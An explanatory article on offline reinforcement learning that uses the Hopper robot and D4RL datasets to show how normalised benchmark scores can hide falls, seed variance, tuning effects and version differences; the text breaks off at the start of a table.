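# Offline reinforcement learning benchmarks, from Hopper to CityLearn, and the reliability of learned controllers

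## Learning a controller from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning, called batch reinforcement learning in older papers, trains a controller from recorded data, without letting it try actions on the system while it learns. It is most appealing where trial and error is dangerous or expensive. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine. No hospital would let a half-trained program choose treatments, but hospitals have long records of what physicians did and how patients fared. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *NeoRL*, make a similar case for industrial control, where running systems produce data anyway and experiments put the plant at risk. Researchers compare the methods on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks and datasets, most of them simulated. How well a high benchmark ranking predicts performance on a real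 system depends on how the methods work and what the scores measure.

### A heating controller as the example

A controller for a house's heating, for example, reads the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the time of day once an hour. These readings form the state. The controller then sets the heater's power, which is its action. At the end of the hour it receives a reward, a single number that here equals comfort points minus the cost of the electricity. A day of 24 decisions makes one episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that episode. A policy is the rule that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. An ordinary thermostat follows a simple policy (heat below 19 degrees, stop above 21), while a learned policy is usually a neural network. During training, most algorithms discount future rewards slightly by multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead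 by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ just under 1.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the controller repeatedly acts, observes the reward and adjusts its policy. In the offline setting, the algorithm instead gets a fixed dataset of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ (state, action, reward and next state) and must produce the best policy it can from that data alone. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the data, and it often includes added noise. In the house, it might be the thermostat with occasional random changes to the power setting, which add variety to the log. The thermostat without those changes is the working policy, and a new controller is worth installing only if it performs better than that.

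If the data include no night when heating early at a cheap rate saved money, an algorithm may have no way to discover that it can. Levine and colleagues set this problem aside because no algorithm can solve it, and assume that the data cover the high-reward states well enough. Even then, a harder problem remains. A policy can only do better than the data by sometimes acting differently, so the algorithm must estimate what would have happened if a different action had been taken from the one recorded.

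### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on a fixed dataset

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, estimates a function $Q(s,a)$: the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions from then on. For each recorded transition it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards a target,

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The data contain $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, but not $a'$. The maximum covers every action available in the next state, including actions that never appear in the records. For those actions, the neural network's estimate depends only on its fit to other states and actions.

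Suppose the log includes an evening state and a night state, and the heater has two settings, low and high. At night the behaviour policy always chose low, which earned a reward of 5 and ended the episode. High would have earned 2, because it overheats the bedrooms and wastes power, but the log has no example of this. In the daytime records more heat went with more comfort, so the network extrapolates and estimates the value of high at night as 9. In the evening the log shows low with a reward of 1, followed by the night state. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the correct target for the evening is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$, but Q-learning computes $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$. The resulting policy chooses high at night, so its actual return is $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$, compared with the estimated 9.1 and the 5.5 that the behaviour policy earned.

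The 9 was bad luck, but taking the maximum makes such an error almost certain. Suppose there are ten untried settings, each truly worth 4, and the network's error on each is independently +3 or −3 with equal chance. The errors average zero, but the chance that at least one setting is estimated at 7, above the 5 of the recorded action, is 1,023 in 1,024, and Q-learning picks the highest estimate. Because each target builds on the estimate for the next state, the error then spreads to estimates for earlier times in the day.

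A controller that could act would soon correct this by trying high and receiving 2. If each update moves the estimate halfway to the observed result, the value falls from 9 to 5.5 and then to 3.75, so the controller returns to low after two bad nights. An offline controller can't try high during training, so it never gets this correction. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this fault extrapolation error. Their analysis implies that if a table replaces the network, an untried action permanently keeps its initial value. A table initialized at 9 would therefore never correct the error, although one initialized at 0 would happen to protect the house. With a network, nobody can hold that initial value constant, because every update for a recorded state and action also changes the values of unrecorded ones.

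The same paper demonstrates this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Joint torques vary continuously, so a program cannot list every action to find the one with the highest value. An actor-critic method instead trains a policy network, the actor, to output actions to which the Q-network, the critic, assigns high values. Fujimoto and colleagues trained one such method, DDPG, without interaction on a million steps from a deliberately noisy training run and on a million steps from an expert policy. In a third and most informative test, two DDPG agents learned from identical data, but only one controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial. The agent trained on expert data quickly began to choose actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

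More data does not reliably fix this problem. Levine and colleagues reproduce learning curves from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in which the return rises and then falls sharply as training continues, even with larger datasets. However, they note that standard actor-critic methods can do very well when the behaviour policy picks actions uniformly at random, because no action then lies outside the data. The way a benchmark's data is generated can therefore matter as much as the task.

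This problem is called distribution shift, a mismatch between the states and actions in the data and those the learned policy produces. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that only the actions shift during training, because the algorithm computes its targets at recorded states. Once the policy runs, the states shift too. A controller that heats differently from the thermostat produces indoor temperatures that the thermostat never allowed, and training has not tested its choices at those temperatures.

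### Five ways to learn from the records

Most remedies are pessimistic, meaning that they assign low value to actions the data do not cover or keep the policy close to the data. The night-time example shows how they differ in where they apply this pessimism.

Behavioural cloning (BC) is supervised learning that copies the recorded actions, usually by minimising the squared difference $(\pi(s) - a)^2$ between the policy's action and the recorded one. It uses neither value estimates nor rewards. On the night records it would choose low and earn 5. Qin and colleagues observe that BC can hardly outperform the behaviour policy, and *Expert or not?* (2025) adds that it can do poorly on data that mix expert with irrelevant behaviour. If half the night records show a power setting of 0.2 and half show the heater off, a squared-error fit gives 0.1, a setting that appears in none of the records. Mistakes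 also compound. Levine and colleagues consider a policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on states like those in the data. Their worst-case bound on its number of mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\varepsilon$, even if every recorded action was optimal. The bound grows only as $H\varepsilon$ for a learner that can visit new states and obtain the right action there. For an hourly controller over one day, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two terms come to 5.8 and 0.24 mistakes.

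Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, changes the value function. To the usual squared error it adds a penalty,

$$\alpha \left( \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}[Q(s,a)] \right),$$

which pushes down the values of actions that the current policy favours and pushes up those of recorded actions. Nothing in the night records holds the 9 in place, so a strong enough penalty drives it down until low ranks first. Kumar and colleagues prove that for a large enough $\alpha$, with high probability, the policy's expected value under this Q-function does not exceed its true value at any recorded state. The proof assumes for simplicity that the behaviour policy gives every action some probability in every recorded state, which is exactly what the night records lack. Nor does a lower bound make the policy good. With $\alpha$ too high, every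 departure from the data looks bad and the method comes close to copying.

TD3+BC applies the pessimism to the policy. The underlying algorithm, TD3, is an actor-critic method with two critics; it uses the smaller of their two estimates, which, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, reduces overestimation. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a single cloning term to the actor's objective and normalised the states. The actor now maximises the average, over the recorded pairs $(s, a)$, of

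$$\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - (a - \pi(s))^2.$$

$\lambda$ weights estimated value against squared distance from the recorded action. If low is a power of 0.2 and high is a power of 0.8, high gains $4\lambda$ in estimated value and loses 0.36 in squared distance, so low scores better than high only when $\lambda$ is below 0.09. A large enough overestimate can still outweigh the distance penalty. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) extends this method to build ReBRAC. ReBRAC subtracts a second distance penalty, with its own weight, inside the critic's target, so an unfamiliar action at night also lowers the value of the evening step that leads to it. It also includes smaller changes, such as deeper networks.

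Keeping a learned policy close to the behaviour policy can hurt performance when the data are poor. Levine and colleagues describe a corridor where the goal is to the right but the behaviour policy strongly prefers stepping left. A policy that has to match how often each action was recorded misses the best route, while one that only has to avoid unrecorded actions can find it.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates an unrecorded action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) replaces the maximum in the target with an upper expectile of the values of recorded actions. An expectile is a lopsided average that minimises squared errors weighted by $\tau$ where an action's value lies above the estimate and by $1 - \tau$ where it lies below. If half of the night records show low, worth 5, and half show the heater off, worth 1, the expectile is $1 + 4\tau$. This is the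 plain average of 3 at $\tau = 0.5$, 3.8 at $\tau = 0.7$, and nearly 5 as $\tau$ approaches 1, and the imaginary 9 is not used in the calculation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents 0.7 as a compromise between using the best recorded actions and being misled by noise in a finite sample. Finally, IQL trains the policy with a weighted form of BC, which copies the better recorded actions more strongly.

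Model-based methods reintroduce trial and error in simulation. They fit a network to the recorded transitions to predict the reward and the next state. In one common variant, which Levine and colleagues trace back to the classic Dyna algorithm, they train the policy partly on transitions the model generates. A policy trained this way can learn to favor actions that look good only because the model is wrong, just as Q-learning can favor actions whose values it overestimates. MOPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, subtracts a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty from each predicted reward, giving $\hat r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)$, and estimates $u$ from an ensemble of models. If the models predict a reward of 9 for high heat at night with an uncertainty of 5, then $\lambda = 1$ reduces it to 4, below the 5 for low heat. This protection depends on the quality of the uncertainty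 estimate. If all the models have fitted the same daytime pattern, they may predict 9 with little uncertainty, and the penalty then almost vanishes.

### The normalised score and the test in the simulator

Rewards come in arbitrary units, so benchmarks rescale the return. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, set out the usual formula along with the benchmark of that name:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random}}{\text{expert} - \text{random}}.$$

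Scores are scaled so that a policy that picks actions uniformly at random scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100. If the random policy for a heating system returns 20 points a day and the expert returns 120, a learned controller that returns 100 scores 80. A controller can score below 0 if it does worse than the random policy, or above 100 if it does better than the expert.

The formula does not include the policy already in use. If the thermostat already returns 110, it would score 90, and switching to the learned controller, which scored 80, would leave the household worse off. The meaning of "expert" also varies, and scores from two benchmarks are comparable only if their references match. For the walking robots, Fu and colleagues use a trained reinforcement learning agent, for some mazes the hand-designed controller that generated the data, and for other tasks an estimate of the highest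 possible score. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) uses the average return in the dataset itself. If the log of the nudged thermostat averages 95 points a day, the controller that scored 80 scores 107 under this definition, with the reference set to 100.

Someone has to run a policy to measure its return, because the policy takes actions whose results are not in the recorded data. Fu and colleagues rejected real systems for a public benchmark because tests on them are hard to standardise and share. They also judged that offline policy evaluation (OPE), which estimates a policy's return from recorded data alone, was not yet reliable enough. They chose simulation as a compromise. The simulator that generated the data also runs the finished policy and measures its return accurately, and any laboratory can use it to repeat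 the test.

This arrangement tests the policy in the same environment that produced the records, so only the policy changes. It also makes it tempting to tune settings by running candidates in the simulator, which Fu and colleagues warn leads to overly optimistic expectations of a system that has to learn entirely offline. Their protocol therefore uses separate tasks for tuning and final evaluation. Qin and colleagues object that many plants have no such simulator, and that an operator with an inexpensive one could make better use of it by training a policy in it.

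### Four meanings of reliability

A learned controller can be reliable in several senses, and a high normalised score is direct evidence of only one, a good average over episodes. The average is a natural measure for comparing how much different algorithms extract from the data, but a household needs to know more than the average about its controller.

The score does not measure how often bad episodes occur. A controller that earns 100 points every day has the same average, and the same score of 80, as one that earns 110 on nine days out of ten and 10 on the other. On its bad day, the second controller does worse than random heating. Fujimoto and Gu looked for this pattern in simulated robots by comparing the worst of ten test episodes with the average. Policies that TD3 trained online, by acting, typically varied little between episodes, but those from every offline method they examined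 varied widely, including TD3+BC, whose policies contain no randomness of their own. They hypothesise that the offline policies generalise poorly to states not visited in training, but leave the problem open.

Repeating the training can produce a different policy, because training starts from random numbers set by a seed. Tarasov and colleagues trained TD3+BC and ReBRAC with ten new seeds on each D4RL dataset they used. On one Hopper dataset, TD3+BC had a mean normalised score of 55.1 with a standard deviation of 31.7 across seeds, while ReBRAC had a mean of 98.1 and a standard deviation of 5.3. An engineer who trains once gets only one result from that spread. The result can also depend on when training stops. Fujimoto and Gu found large swings in performance across the last ten evaluations of policies during training. With a simulator, an engineer can see these swings and choose a better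 stopping point, but a policy trained offline may not get a real test until it is deployed.

A controller must also respect safety limits when conditions change. Suppose a house must never fall below 8 degrees because the pipes may freeze. A reward that combines comfort and electricity costs does not enforce this limit, because a policy may let the temperature drop through an expensive night and make up the lost reward during the day. Safety benchmarks therefore record violations in a signal separate from reward, called the cost. If the log comes from mild winters, a cold snap brings states that no method has seen, and a simulator with the same mild winters will not include one in the final test. A controller can therefore earn the same high return from every seed and on every simulated day, yet let the pipes freeze in the first hard frost. Qin and colleagues list changing environments among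 the differences between real systems and benchmarks, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that D4RL does not explore randomness in the environment in depth.

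## Hopper: the simulated robot and how it is scored

In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling over. The most common version comes from Gym, a library of test tasks that OpenAI released in 2016 and that the Farama Foundation now maintains as Gymnasium. The MuJoCo physics engine computes the robot's motion. D4RL's recorded Hopper data come from the Gym version, so that version's rules determine what a good score on those data can mean.

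### The robot and its reward

The robot moves in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. Three hinges connect its torso, thigh, leg and foot. The Farama Foundation's current documentation page, *Hopper*, lists the 11 numbers the policy observes: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three joints, and six velocities. Each action sets three torques, one per hinge, each between −1 and 1. The simulator applies them for 0.008 seconds and then returns the next observation. An episode lasts at most 1,000 of these steps, or 8 seconds.

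The reward for each step is

$$r = 1 + v - 0.001\,(a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2),$$

where $v$ is the torso's forward speed in metres per second and $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the torques. The 1 is a bonus for staying up. The robot starts with its torso at a height of about 1.25 metres, and the episode ends early if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. It also ends if any other observed value reaches 100 in either direction. An older edition of the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page gives the same three reward terms and the same kinds of fall rule for version 3, which Qin and colleagues used in NeoRL. Before version 5, the robot also received the bonus on the step in which it fell, which adds a single point to an episode.

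### What standing still earns

Each step's forward reward is the distance covered divided by 0.008 seconds, so every metre forward is worth 125 points, however fast the robot covers it. The bonus is worth up to 1,000 points per episode. The torque penalty hardly matters, since running all three joints at full torque for the whole episode subtracts 3 points, the reward for 2.4 centimetres of travel.

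A robot that balances on the spot for all 1,000 steps thus earns about 1,000. In NeoRL, Qin and colleagues report a return of 5 for a random policy and 3,294 for their expert. On a scale between those two values, standing still scores

$$100 \times \frac{1000 - 5}{3294 - 5} \approx 30.$$

If the expert stays up to the end, its other 2,294 points correspond to about 18 metres of travel, at 2.3 metres per second.

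A robot that hops at the expert's speed and falls after 2.4 seconds also scores 30. So does a policy that matches the expert in three episodes out of ten and falls immediately in the other seven. A middling score therefore doesn't show whether the robot hopped or stayed upright. The average episode length would reveal the robot that stands still, but a reader needs the individual episodes to distinguish a fast hopper that always falls from a policy that matches the expert only some of the time.

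The comparison with the working policy can mislead in the same way. The working policy behind NeoRL's low-quality Hopper data returned 508, and a robot that never left its starting point would return nearly twice that. Of the 63 average returns that Qin and colleagues report for learned policies on Hopper, seven lie between 986 and 1,055. Qin and colleagues do not describe how those robots moved, so they may have stood still, crept forward, or hopped and fallen.

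Learning algorithms sometimes settle on standing still. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained simulated robots by randomly perturbing a policy's weights and moving towards the changes that raised the return. The survival bonuses, including Hopper's, led their method to policies that stood still for a thousand steps. A robot that has learned to balance earns 1,000 points by standing still for that long. If its first attempt at hopping covers one metre and ends in a fall after 100 steps, it earns only about 225.

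Earlier in training, when the robot falls whatever it does, diving forward scores better, because gaining half a metre on the way down adds 62 points. *A K-fold Method for Baseline Estimation in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2017) describes this dive as a poor solution to avoid. That paper used a version of Hopper from another library, rllab, which has 20 observed numbers and a torque penalty five times as large.

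Removing the bonus can make learning harder. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then tested every policy without the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. Too large a bonus produced a walker that balanced but never stepped forward, and with no bonus the algorithm struggled to find a basic gait.

### The same task in three versions

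*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) tested whether a method that does well on one version of Hopper also does well on another, using three online methods and 30 seeds. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an actor-critic method that encourages varied actions so that the policy keeps exploring. Model-based policy optimization (MBPO) adds transitions predicted by a learned model to SAC's training data. Aligned latent models (ALM) learns a compressed description of the state, a model that predicts the next description, and a policy that uses the description to choose actions. The experiment trained each method from scratch on each version and did not transfer trained policies between versions.

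The second robot comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of MuJoCo tasks. Its torso has an extra link, which adds a fourth joint to control. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, part of a uniform structure that *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) recommends for measuring performance across the suite. If the robot falls, the episode still continues to step 1,000, but the robot receives no reward while it is down. To isolate the effect of continuing after a fall, Voelcker and colleagues also ran the Gym robot with early termination switched off.

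| Version | Does a fall end the episode? | SAC | MBPO | ALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | Yes | Solves the task | Level with SAC or better | Level with SAC or better |
| Gym, termination off | No | About the same return as before | Struggles | About the same return as before |
| DeepMind Control | No | Struggles | No reward | No reward |

A reader would choose one of the model-based methods based on the Gym results, but SAC based on the DeepMind Control results, where even recent algorithms reach only about 500 of the 1,000 possible points. Voelcker and colleagues kept the settings from each method's original paper or reference code, and moderate tuning did not fix the poor results of MBPO or ALM.

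They also tried DIAYN, short for "Diversity is all you need", which uses no task reward and trains a set of behaviours so that a second network can identify which one is running from the robot's states. In the original work on Gym, the robot learned a variety of moving skills. On DeepMind Control, it mostly took up a distinct pose within the first 50 to 100 steps and held it. Different poses are easy to tell apart, and without early termination the robot can hold one on the ground as well as upright. Early termination had therefore contributed to the moving skills learned on Gym.

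Termination alone does not explain the other results. ALM kept its return when Gym stopped ending episodes at a fall, yet it earned nothing on DeepMind Control. The missing termination may explain more of MBPO's result, but *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) found that MBPO did relatively well on a two-legged walker in both suites. The paper also compared the suites' physics. Gym's Hopper has more damping in its joints and more rotational inertia from its motors, and Gym computes motion with smaller time steps and a more accurate integration method. The paper concluded that no single difference accounts for the gap.

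Barkley and Fridovich-Keil extend the finding to 6 Gym tasks and 15 DeepMind Control tasks. MBPO beat or matched SAC on all the Gym tasks, but on 6 of the DeepMind tasks it never improved on an untrained policy. On the DeepMind Hopper tasks, the model's prediction error settled above 100 percent, meaning the errors were larger than the quantities being predicted. On Gym, the error fell well below 25 percent. When they replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, MBPO improved but still did not match SAC on Hopper, so bad predictions were only part of the problem.

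Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced a repairable part of the failure to two design choices in MBPO's model, which predicts the next state and the reward together. The first was to train on both errors without accounting for their different scales. Suppose typical errors are 10 for the state and 0.5 for the reward. In a plain squared-error loss these contribute 100 and 0.25, so reducing the state error by 1 percent helps more than eliminating the reward error. As a result, the network learns the reward badly and predicts it to be near zero. The second choice was to predict the change in the state instead of the next state, which made the predictions more uncertain on these tasks.

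Correcting both problems put MBPO ahead of SAC on five of the seven DeepMind tasks studied and preserved its results on Gym. The two exceptions were the Hopper tasks, standing and hopping. When a contact sensor, whose readings jump when the foot touches the ground, was removed, the corrected MBPO matched SAC on standing but not on hopping. Gym's Hopper observation consists of 11 numbers, none of which comes from a contact sensor.

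Voelcker and colleagues argue that researchers use Hopper as a stand-in for a wider class of problems, so a method should also work on a similar robot with a similar goal. They are responding to the objection that these environments have different joints, observations and rewards, and so should be expected to give different results. Their argument is convincing about benchmark rankings, because an engineer's machine will usually differ from Gym's Hopper by more than one joint and a rescaled reward. The ranking on Gym is therefore weak evidence about which method to choose for that machine.

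The experiment is less informative about the methods themselves. Voelcker and colleagues deliberately chose methods first developed on Gym, which favored the Gym version, and they did not run any method first developed on DeepMind Control on Gym. They note that TD-MPC2, another model-based method, performs strongly on DeepMind Control's Hopper, so the results do not show that model-based learning in general fails there.

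### What carries over to offline learning

SAC, MBPO, ALM and DIAYN all gathered their own data by acting. An online method that learns badly also collects bad data, which makes its next round of learning harder, whereas the offline methods in a benchmark all receive the same data. The reversal between SAC and MBPO therefore does not predict how CQL, IQL or MOPO would rank on DeepMind Control. But a score of 30 is as ambiguous for CQL as for SAC, because the simulator adds up the reward in the same way for every policy.

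The fault in MBPO's reward predictions may also affect offline methods. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found it by gradually feeding MBPO's model the records of a SAC agent that had succeeded on a humanoid robot. The predicted rewards still clustered near zero, even though the data did not come from a failing policy. M2AC, a related method that lowers the reward of uncertain predictions much as MOPO does, also failed on this task until they repaired the model. They did not test MOPO on recorded data, so the risk is plausible but unproven.

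Early termination also affects recorded data. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained ATAC, an offline method, on D4RL's Hopper data after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with their signs reversed. The resulting policies often did much better than both the behaviour policy and BC, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards. They also kept the robot up for longer, although none of the false rewards encouraged this.

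The explanation combines the fall rule with pessimism. Because a fall ends the recording, good episodes are longer than bad ones. A pessimistic method favours behaviour that stays within the recorded data for a long time, which on Hopper means not falling. A high score can therefore come partly from how the recordings end, with little contribution from the reward. Li and colleagues recommend also training each method on false rewards, to measure how much of its score the data alone can produce. They caution that data with a different bias could push a policy away from what its user wants, even with the correct reward.

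Because the fall rule ends the episode, Gym's data contain no robot getting up, and none tilted by more than 11 degrees except in the last state of an episode. An offline policy therefore has no examples of recovery to learn from. The score does not reflect this, because test episodes end at the same point.

### What Hopper omits as a model of a real machine

Gym's Hopper leaves out much of a real machine. That is not a defect in itself, because Hopper was built for comparing algorithms, but it does limit what a score can predict. Readers can use the Farama Foundation's list of adjustable parameters to check what is missing.

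The documentation describes no sensor noise. The policy receives the simulator's own positions and velocities, changed only by limiting each velocity to between -10 and 10. The single noise parameter shifts the starting positions and velocities by at most 0.005, so all the episodes in a 1,000-episode test start almost identically. The documentation mentions no disturbance after the start.

Hopper has no setting for delay either. The torques act during the 0.008 seconds after the policy chooses them, and the next observation shows the result. On a real robot, measuring, computing and driving the motors all take time. Qin and colleagues list delayed actions among the difficulties of real tasks.

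Hopper also doesn't simulate wear. The robot's body comes from a model file, and the documentation describes nothing that loosens a joint or weakens a motor over time. Users can supply a different file, and NeoRL-2, a later benchmark, includes a Hopper with random friction, but the standard robot's body is the same in every episode. The reward also gives a policy almost no reason to spare the motors, because the penalty for using them is at most 3 points.

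Hopper has no penalty for falling, so a robot that falls loses only the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode. The next episode starts with the robot undamaged and upright. At the expert's speed, falling halfway through an episode loses a robot about 1,650 points and falling on the last step loses it at most a few, although a real robot would cost the same to repair after either fall.

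## D4RL: how the Hopper datasets are made and what a high score can hide

Before 2020, most papers on offline reinforcement learning tested their methods on data from agents trained online, on tasks designed for online learning. Fu and colleagues saw several problems with this. Real logs come from people, hand-written controllers and mixtures of both, so they look little like records of a learning agent. Earlier work had also found that simple baselines did about as well on such data as new algorithms, so the tests could not separate good methods from ordinary ones. There was also no standard evaluation protocol.

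Fu and colleagues built D4RL, short for "Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning". Its mazes test whether a method can join the first half of one recorded route to the second half of another, which they call stitching. Its robot-hand and kitchen tasks include demonstrations by people, and its traffic and driving tasks use models of human drivers or hand-designed controllers. They included Hopper and two other walking robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, mainly for consistency with earlier papers.

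The first results supported the concern about easy data. On one Hopper dataset, behavioural cloning scored 111.9, above the reference expert. In the largest maze for a four-legged robot, CQL did best with 15.8, and eight of the ten methods scored 0. Hopper's data come mostly from trained agents, and Fu and colleagues warned that benchmarks built mostly on such data can give a misleading picture of progress.

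### Five datasets from one robot

All five Hopper datasets come from neural-network policies, and they differ in how far training had gone. The sizes below are from the 2020 release, and the averages are from Li and colleagues, who measured a later version of the data.

| Dataset | Source of the data | Transitions | Average episode, in steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A network with random initial weights | 1,000,000 | 22 | 1.2 |
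| Medium | A SAC agent whose training stopped early | 1,000,000 | 457 | 44.3 |
| Medium-replay | Everything the agent recorded while learning, up to the medium level | 200,920 | 197 | 15.0 |
| Medium-expert | Medium and expert data in equal parts | 2,000,000 | 622 | 64.8 |
| Expert | A fully trained agent | Not listed | 973 | 108.5 |

The medium and medium-replay datasets pose different problems. The medium data come from one policy of fixed ability, which hops well but falls less than halfway through the full 1,000 steps. The medium-replay data come from many policies, starting with the first clumsy attempts, so they contain more kinds of behaviour despite having only a fifth as many transitions.

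Medium-expert is split evenly by transitions, but about a third of its episodes come from the expert, because the expert's episodes are about twice as long. A million transitions make roughly 2,190 medium episodes and only about 1,030 expert ones. These counts reproduce the dataset's average episode length of 622 steps and its average score of 64.8.

### From a return to a score

D4RL's reference expert for Hopper is a SAC agent with an average return of 3,234.3. The published scores imply a return of about −20 for uniformly random actions. That value is negative because the random robot loses more by moving backwards than it gains before it falls. Fu and colleagues report an average return of 923.5 for BC on the medium data, so its score is

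$$100 \times \frac{923.5 + 20.3}{3234.3 + 20.3} = 29.0.$$

On the same scale, a robot that stands still for a whole episode scores 31, slightly more than the BC policy trained on a million transitions of hopping.

Scores can also exceed 100. The policy that generated the expert data averages 108.5, above the reference expert's 100, and several methods reach about 112. A policy trained on the expert data that scores 100 has therefore done worse than the policy it learned from.

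Published scores can also contain errors. For CQL on the medium data, Fu and colleagues report a normalised score of 58.0 in one table and a return of 2,557.3 in another, which converts to a score of 79.2. The two tables would agree if the entries for Hopper and Walker2d were swapped in one of them. Anyone who copies a baseline from an older paper copies its errors too, and this 21-point difference is larger than the gain many new methods claim.

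### Tuning on other robots, and on Hopper itself

Every offline method has settings that a researcher must choose, such as the weight it gives to pessimism. D4RL's protocol allows researchers to tune these settings in the simulator only on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They must then run the method without further changes on Hopper and on a four-legged robot called Ant. Hopper therefore represents a new system on which nobody can experiment.

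*Improving TD3-BC* (2022) notes that many papers report results for settings optimised across tasks, and calls this unrealistic where trials on the real system are limited or forbidden. Fujimoto and Gu found no mention of separate tuning tasks in the papers on CQL and on Fisher-BRC, another pessimistic method. Both methods included small programming changes besides their main idea. CQL, for example, first trained its actor by imitation, and Fisher-BRC added a constant bonus to every reward. When Fujimoto and Gu removed such changes, performance dropped sharply on many D4RL datasets. They concluded that the changes had probably been chosen with those datasets in mind, and that there was too little evidence that they would help elsewhere.

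To measure how much trying several policies in the simulator raises the score, Tarasov and colleagues trained policies under many settings, drew one or more at random, and computed the expected score of the best one drawn. Suppose half of the settings give 110 and half give 10. One draw yields 60 on average, the better of two yields 85, and the best of three yields 97.5, although the method has not changed. The Hopper results nearly follow this pattern.

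| Dataset and method | One policy | Best of two | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, TD3+BC | 39.8 | 57.7 | 66.5 |
| Medium, ReBRAC | 69.5 | 86.6 | 92.8 |
| Expert, ReBRAC | 58.3 | 80.7 | 90.8 |
| Medium-expert, TD3+BC | 55.0 | 79.3 | 90.9 |
| Medium-expert, IQL | 83.3 | 98.5 | 104.1 |

The first column is the relevant one for an engineer who can deploy only one policy and has no good way to choose it. Papers that tune in the simulator report scores nearer the last column or beyond it. On the medium-expert data, the difference for TD3+BC is 36 points, which matters far more to that engineer than the few points between leading methods.

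### Version numbers

The name of a Hopper dataset ends in a version number, and scores from different versions should not be compared directly. The 2020 paper describes version 0, while most later work, including Li and colleagues' work, uses version 2. BC's scores show the change most directly because BC only copies the data. From version 0 to version 2, its score rose from 29.0 to 53.3 on the medium dataset and fell from 111.9 to 53.6 on medium-expert.

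Differences between BC implementations explain little of the first gap. Fujimoto and Gu wrote their own implementation, ran it on the version 0 data, and got 30.0 on medium, within a point of the original figure. A score of 60 on "Hopper medium" is therefore about twice the BC score on version 0 but barely above it on version 2.

D4RL's maintained successor is Minari, a library of offline datasets from the Farama Foundation. Anyone comparing a new Minari score with an old D4RL score also needs to check whether the data and the simulator are still the same.

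### Falls behind a high average

Fujimoto and Gu tested separately for the two weaknesses they found in offline policies, bad episodes hidden by a good average and performance swings late in training. They trained every method for a million steps and ran ten test episodes after every 5,000. For the first test, they computed the percentage by which the final policy's worst episode fell below the average of its ten. Suppose nine episodes return 3,500 and the tenth returns 700. The average is 3,220, which normalises to 99.6, and that score doesn't show that the worst episode is 78 percent below the average. For the second test, they compared the last ten evaluations, which span the final 5 percent of training, and computed how far the worst evaluation fell below the average of the ten.

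Only the offline policies did badly on these tests. Hopper episodes start almost identically, but a tiny difference can still lead such a policy into states that its training never covered.

Differences between training runs are a third source of variation. On the Hopper medium-expert data, Fujimoto and Gu report a score of 90.6 for Fisher-BRC, with a standard deviation of 43.3 across five seeds. Four runs at about 112 and one at about 4 would produce almost exactly these figures. If that is what happened, no run scored near 90, and an engineer who trained once would have had a one-in-five chance of getting a robot that could hardly hop. TD3+BC scored 112.2 on the same data with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the variation between runs depends heavily on the method.

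Later measurements by Li and colleagues show that a policy can score above 100 and still fall regularly. They trained ATAC, the pessimistic method from their wrong-reward experiments, with the correct reward on medium-expert data and ran 50 test episodes for each of ten seeds. The average score was 104.2, but the average episode lasted 930 of 1,000 steps. Over 500 episodes, about 35,000 steps were missing. One fall can remove at most 999 steps, so at least 35 episodes (7 percent) ended in a fall. If the falls came halfway through on average, there were about 70 (14 percent). The average score still beat the reference expert's because the complete episodes scored well above 100.

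Average episode length is easy to report and immediately shows this weakness on Hopper. Fujimoto and Gu criticised the practice of reporting only the final policy's mean return, and they questioned whether offline methods were ready for safety-critical uses. Their own method differs from TD3 by only a few lines of code and has the same weakness, so they attributed it to offline training in general.

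### High scores from wrong rewards

Li and colleagues got good hopping from false rewards, but the result depended strongly on the dataset. The table gives ATAC's scores, all measured with the true reward.

| Dataset | BC | True reward | True reward, falls removed | All rewards zero | Random rewards | Negated rewards |
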